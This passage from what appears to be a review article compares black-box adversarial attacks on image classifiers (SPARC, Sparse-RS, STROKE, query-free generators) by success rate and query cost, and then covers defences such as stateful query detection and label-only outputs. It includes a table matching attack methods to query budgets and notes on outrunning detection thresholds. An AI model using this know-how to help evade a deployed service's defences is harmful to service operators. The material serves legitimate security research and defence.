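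Both methods measure the effect of removing a region, so they produce evidence maps. For an attack limited to small changes, the tester could instead estimate the target's sensitivity in each cell of a 7 × 7 grid. Testing 100 random patterns per cell would take 4,900 queries.

### SPARC: a short map and large segments

Ho, Nguyen and Le, in *SPARC*, a paper for the ESANN conference in April 2026, avoid the cost of a detailed map by working with segments, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Their attack has four steps:

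1. Divide the picture into segments with QuickShift, a standard segmentation method.
2. Hide random sets of segments, query the target with each masked picture, and score the segments with the RISE formula.
3. Share out a fixed total change among the segments in proportion to their scores, and spread each segment's share evenly over its pixels. Apply the changes to about 5% of the segments at a time, most important first, until the label changes.
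4. If the label hasn't changed, make stronger changes to the top 5% of segments, up to an l2 limit.

Ho and colleagues tested the attack on Inception-v3 with 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the network had classified correctly. The untargeted attack succeeded on 99.6% of them with an average of 72 queries, including those for the map. EigenBA had the next lowest average in the comparison, at 383 queries.

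The paper doesn't state the number of masks, but the average must be below 72, far fewer than the thousands RISE uses. If the attack queries the target once after each 5% of the segments, step 3 takes at most 20 queries, so most of the 72 are probably used to build the map. With 50 masks, the plain RISE formula would rank regions 3 and 4 of the earlier example in the wrong order 33% of the time, and regions 1 and 2 only 7% of the time. A map built from so few masks can probably identify a dominant segment but not rank the rest reliably.

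The attacks in the comparison don't share a perturbation limit:

| Attack | Untargeted success | Queries | Average l2 size | Targeted success | Queries | Average l2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 99.6% | 72 | 2.62 | 65.7% | 1,614 | 0.48 |
| SimBA | 99.0% | 1,433 | 3.96 | 74.4% | 5,762 | 8.42 |
| EigenBA | 98.6% | 383 | 3.62 | 80.6% | 2,730 | 7.93 |
| Square Attack | 92.9% | 1,100 | 5.0 | 78.0% | 16,746 | 3.0 |
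| BABIES-DCT | 87.9% | 1,907 | 5.0 | 99.2% | 9,429 | 12.0 |

SPARC's untargeted perturbations were the smallest on average, but its l2 limit was 20. Square Attack and BABIES-DCT both averaged exactly 5.0, which was probably their limit. SPARC could therefore make much larger changes to the hardest pictures, and the paper doesn't report its success rate within 5.0. SPARC fooled the classifier on only six more pictures in a thousand than SimBA did, which could be chance. The reduction in queries is too large to be chance, although the different limits may have contributed.

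For targeted attacks, SPARC builds its changes from the differences between the picture and photographs of the desired class. Its lower success rate of 65.7% may partly reflect its much smaller perturbations. The map may also be less useful here, because a region with strong evidence for the current class isn't necessarily a good place to add evidence for another. The average of 1,614 queries either leaves out failures or includes many failed searches that stopped early, because failures counted at the full limit of 20,000 would alone contribute 6,860 queries to the average.

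Ho and colleagues didn't run SPARC with a proxy's map, a random ranking or equal changes to all segments. The low query count could therefore come from changing whole segments at once, whichever segments the attack starts with.

### Starting from an object detector

Dai, Liu and colleagues' Saliency Attack (2022) starts from the region marked by a network trained to find the most prominent object in a picture, then uses queries to the target to narrow the perturbation to a smaller part of that region. They mainly wanted to make the changes harder to notice, partly because online services often screen for unusual inputs. In Ho and colleagues' comparison, Saliency Attack succeeded on 87.5% of pictures, but they report neither perturbation sizes nor query counts for that test.

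In *Object-Attentional Untargeted Adversarial Attack*, Zhou, Wang and Zhu (2022) run SimBA only inside the area that both an object detector and a prominent-object network mark. The detector recognises only the object types in COCO, a standard image collection, so they tested only ImageNet pictures that contain those objects.

An object detector used as the proxy shows where the object is but not which parts a classifier relies on. *Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack* (2021) argues that a foreground mask doesn't rank the parts of an object, and that its sharp boundary can make the perturbation easier to see. The paper's attack instead trains a network to produce both a graded map and the perturbation.

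### Searching without a map

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) starts with k random pixels and sets each to a random extreme colour. At each step, the attack swaps some of those pixels for others with new random colours, queries the target, and keeps the swap if the loss falls. It swaps fewer pixels over time, so the search moves from broad exploration to small adjustments.

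When it could change 150 of the 50,176 pixels, Sparse-RS succeeded on every correctly classified picture for a VGG-16 network. It took 171 queries on average, and the median was only 25. Croce and colleagues also compared it with attacks that use the target's gradient. The table shows each network's error rate with 50 changed pixels, counting pictures it already got wrong:

| Attack | How it chooses pixels | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
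|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | Random swaps | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| PGD₀ | Gradient steps, keeping 50 pixels | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| JSMA-CE | Map from the target's exact gradient | 42.6% | 39.6% |
| JSMA-CE, black-box | Map from an estimated gradient | 49.6% | 44.8% |

A random search thus did far better than choosing pixels from the target's own gradient map. JSMA-CE did slightly better with an estimated gradient than with the exact one. This is probably because these attacks push pixels to extreme colours, while a gradient predicts only the effect of a small change. GreedyPixel makes small changes, and ordering its pixels by the target's gradient clearly worked better than ordering them at random.

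Williams's multiobjective attack also starts from random pixels, but it ranks any perturbation that fools the target above any that doesn't. It ranks those that fool the target by l2 norm, smallest first, and the rest by loss, lowest first. Unlike PICA's search, it doesn't keep failed perturbations just because they are small.

With 5,000 queries on ResNet-50, this attack succeeded 97.6% of the time and a version of Sparse-RS with the same comparison rule succeeded 96.9% of the time, a difference too small to show which is better. GreedyFool, a white-box attack that picks pixels with large gradients, succeeded 41.2% of the time. The attack's population held two candidates, and removing the step that mixes them made no difference, so the attack works much like Sparse-RS's random swaps.

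Other searches use the results of their own queries or restrict the shapes they try. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Song and Jung, 2026) describes BruSLeAttack (2024) as a Bayesian search that replaces a few pixels with those of a synthetic image. Such a search uses earlier results to estimate which choices are likely to work, so it gradually finds useful locations without drawing a map first.

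*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) covers parts of the picture with thin coloured rectangles. The attack tries 25 random rectangles, keeps the best, and repeats this until the rectangles cover a set share of the picture. Covering 2% takes about 21 rectangles of 24 × 2 pixels, or roughly 525 queries. The attack then removes one rectangle at a time and tries 25 replacements. This stage matters most when the covered area is small. In a test with slightly shorter rectangles, it raised success on ResNet-50 from 64.0% to 84.6% at 1% coverage, but only from 95.6% to 99.4% at 2%.

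Gupta and colleagues reran two competing attacks, neither of which used a map, on the same 500 pictures and hardware as STROKE. STROKE succeeded 98.4% of the time with an average of 796 queries. IMPACT, which evolves irregular patches, reached 95.8% with 839 queries, and the patch version of Sparse-RS reached 92.4% with 1,557. However, STROKE switches to replacements when average coverage across all pictures reaches the limit, so individual pictures can exceed it.

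*How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) directly compares a proxy-map attack with searches that don't use a map. The attack, ECLIPSE, estimates gradients inside a Grad-CAM mask from a DenseNet, and returns to the whole picture when the mask gets too small or the search has sampled most of it. In a test that tried to get cats classified as dogs, Square Attack and the frequency-based version of SimBA needed fewer queries than ECLIPSE, although Square Attack failed on 13 of 150 pictures. ECLIPSE also blurs its gradient estimates, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the mask.

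### Perturbations that need no queries

A generator is a network that turns a picture into a perturbation in a single pass. The attacker trains it to fool a proxy, then uses its perturbations against the target without sending any test queries. Song and Jung studied three generators, trained on ResNet-50, that aim to change about 10% of the pixels by at most 10/255.

During training, a penalty discourages the generator from changing too many pixels. After each pass through the training data, Song and Jung's method raises this penalty if the perturbations cover more than 10% of the picture and lowers it if they cover less. One of the generators, EGS-TSSA, extends TSAA by adding a mask that limits changes to the regions the proxy's feature maps identify as important.

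| Generator | Five convolutional targets, fixed penalty | With feedback | Five transformer targets, fixed penalty | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPG | 33.0% | 42.1% | 9.1% | 13.5% |
| TSAA | 25.2% | 40.8% | 7.5% | 12.7% |
| EGS-TSSA (TSAA with a proxy mask) | 29.2% | 29.5% | 8.9% | 8.5% |

The proxy's mask raised average success on convolutional targets by 4 points with a fixed penalty but lowered it by 11 points with feedback, even though the masked version changed slightly more pixels. Song and Jung also tested the generator's proposed changes before the mask removed some of them. Feedback had made the proposals more effective only outside the marked regions.

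This is direct evidence that a proxy's mask can exclude useful pixels, but it comes from one proxy, one dataset and an attack that can't be corrected by querying the target. Much of the mask's apparent benefit under the fixed penalty also came from making the perturbations sparser. When an attack counted as successful only if it changed at most 10% of a picture's pixels, the mask raised the success rate by 3.1 points across all ten targets, and 2.1 of those points came from bringing more pictures within the limit.

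Success without queries remains low. Under that limit for each picture, the best generator fooled the targets only 15.7% of the time.

### Which option fits which query budget

A map made from the target's answers is worthwhile only if it saves more queries than it takes to make. GreedyPixel averaged 14,149 queries on ImageNet with a random pixel order. A RISE map with 4,000 masks would have to cut that by 28% just to offset its own queries, and one with 8,000 masks by 57%. Ordering pixels by the target's own gradient cut it by 45%, and a RISE map would probably be a worse guide to small changes. Even allowing for the failed runs in these averages, 8,000 masks would be hard to justify. A 50-query occlusion map would offset its own queries if the attack tested about six fewer pixels.

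| Queries per picture | Reasonable choice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | A generated or transferred perturbation | Often fails, especially on a different type of network |
| Up to about 100 | The proxy's gradient as a direction, or a SPARC-style attack on segments | Needs a similar proxy, or larger changes to some pictures |
| Hundreds to a few thousand | Sparse-RS or STROKE if visible marks are acceptable, otherwise a proxy map or a coarse occlusion map | Sparse changes are easy to see, and coarse maps say little about single pixels |
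| Ten thousand or more | A ranking from a proxy, with a RISE map only for a very long search | The ranking may save little, and the map uses thousands of queries |

The boundaries are approximate because the experiments used different targets and limits. A proxy map also remains an option at every budget above zero.

### How a service can detect the search

A stateful defence looks for the runs of near-duplicate pictures that most of these attacks send. It stores recent queries, usually in compressed form, and compares each new picture with them. If it finds too many close matches, the service can slow the account down, block it or refer it for review.

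The threshold has to be low to stop the faster attacks. A service that acts after 50 near-duplicates would interrupt GreedyPixel at its seventh pixel, but Sparse-RS had succeeded on at least half of the VGG-16 pictures by its 25th query. A lower threshold also flags more honest users, such as someone uploading frames from a video. Random masks can make two copies of the same picture look quite different, so the comparison should also match partly hidden copies.

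Panebianco and colleagues point out that some recent attacks can evade stateful defences, but that a firewall may still flag a sudden rise in queries. Rate limits also slow long searches, and fees per query make them more expensive, whether or not the detector recognises them.

A service can also return less information in each answer. SPARC, Sparse-RS, STROKE and Williams's attack all use confidence scores, so returning only a label prevents them from working as designed. Adding random noise is less effective. In Williams's tests on ResNet-50, a noise-based defence lowered the attack's success rate only from 97.6% to 97.2%, although the average l2 size of the perturbations more than doubled.

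Monitoring can't catch a generated perturbation, because the target receives only the finished picture. The service then has to inspect each picture individually, and how well this works varies widely between attacks. Panebianco and colleagues trained detectors to separate altered pictures from clean ones by their frequency patterns. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored 0.96 for Square Attack, 0.63 for SimBA and 0.50 for ECLIPSE.
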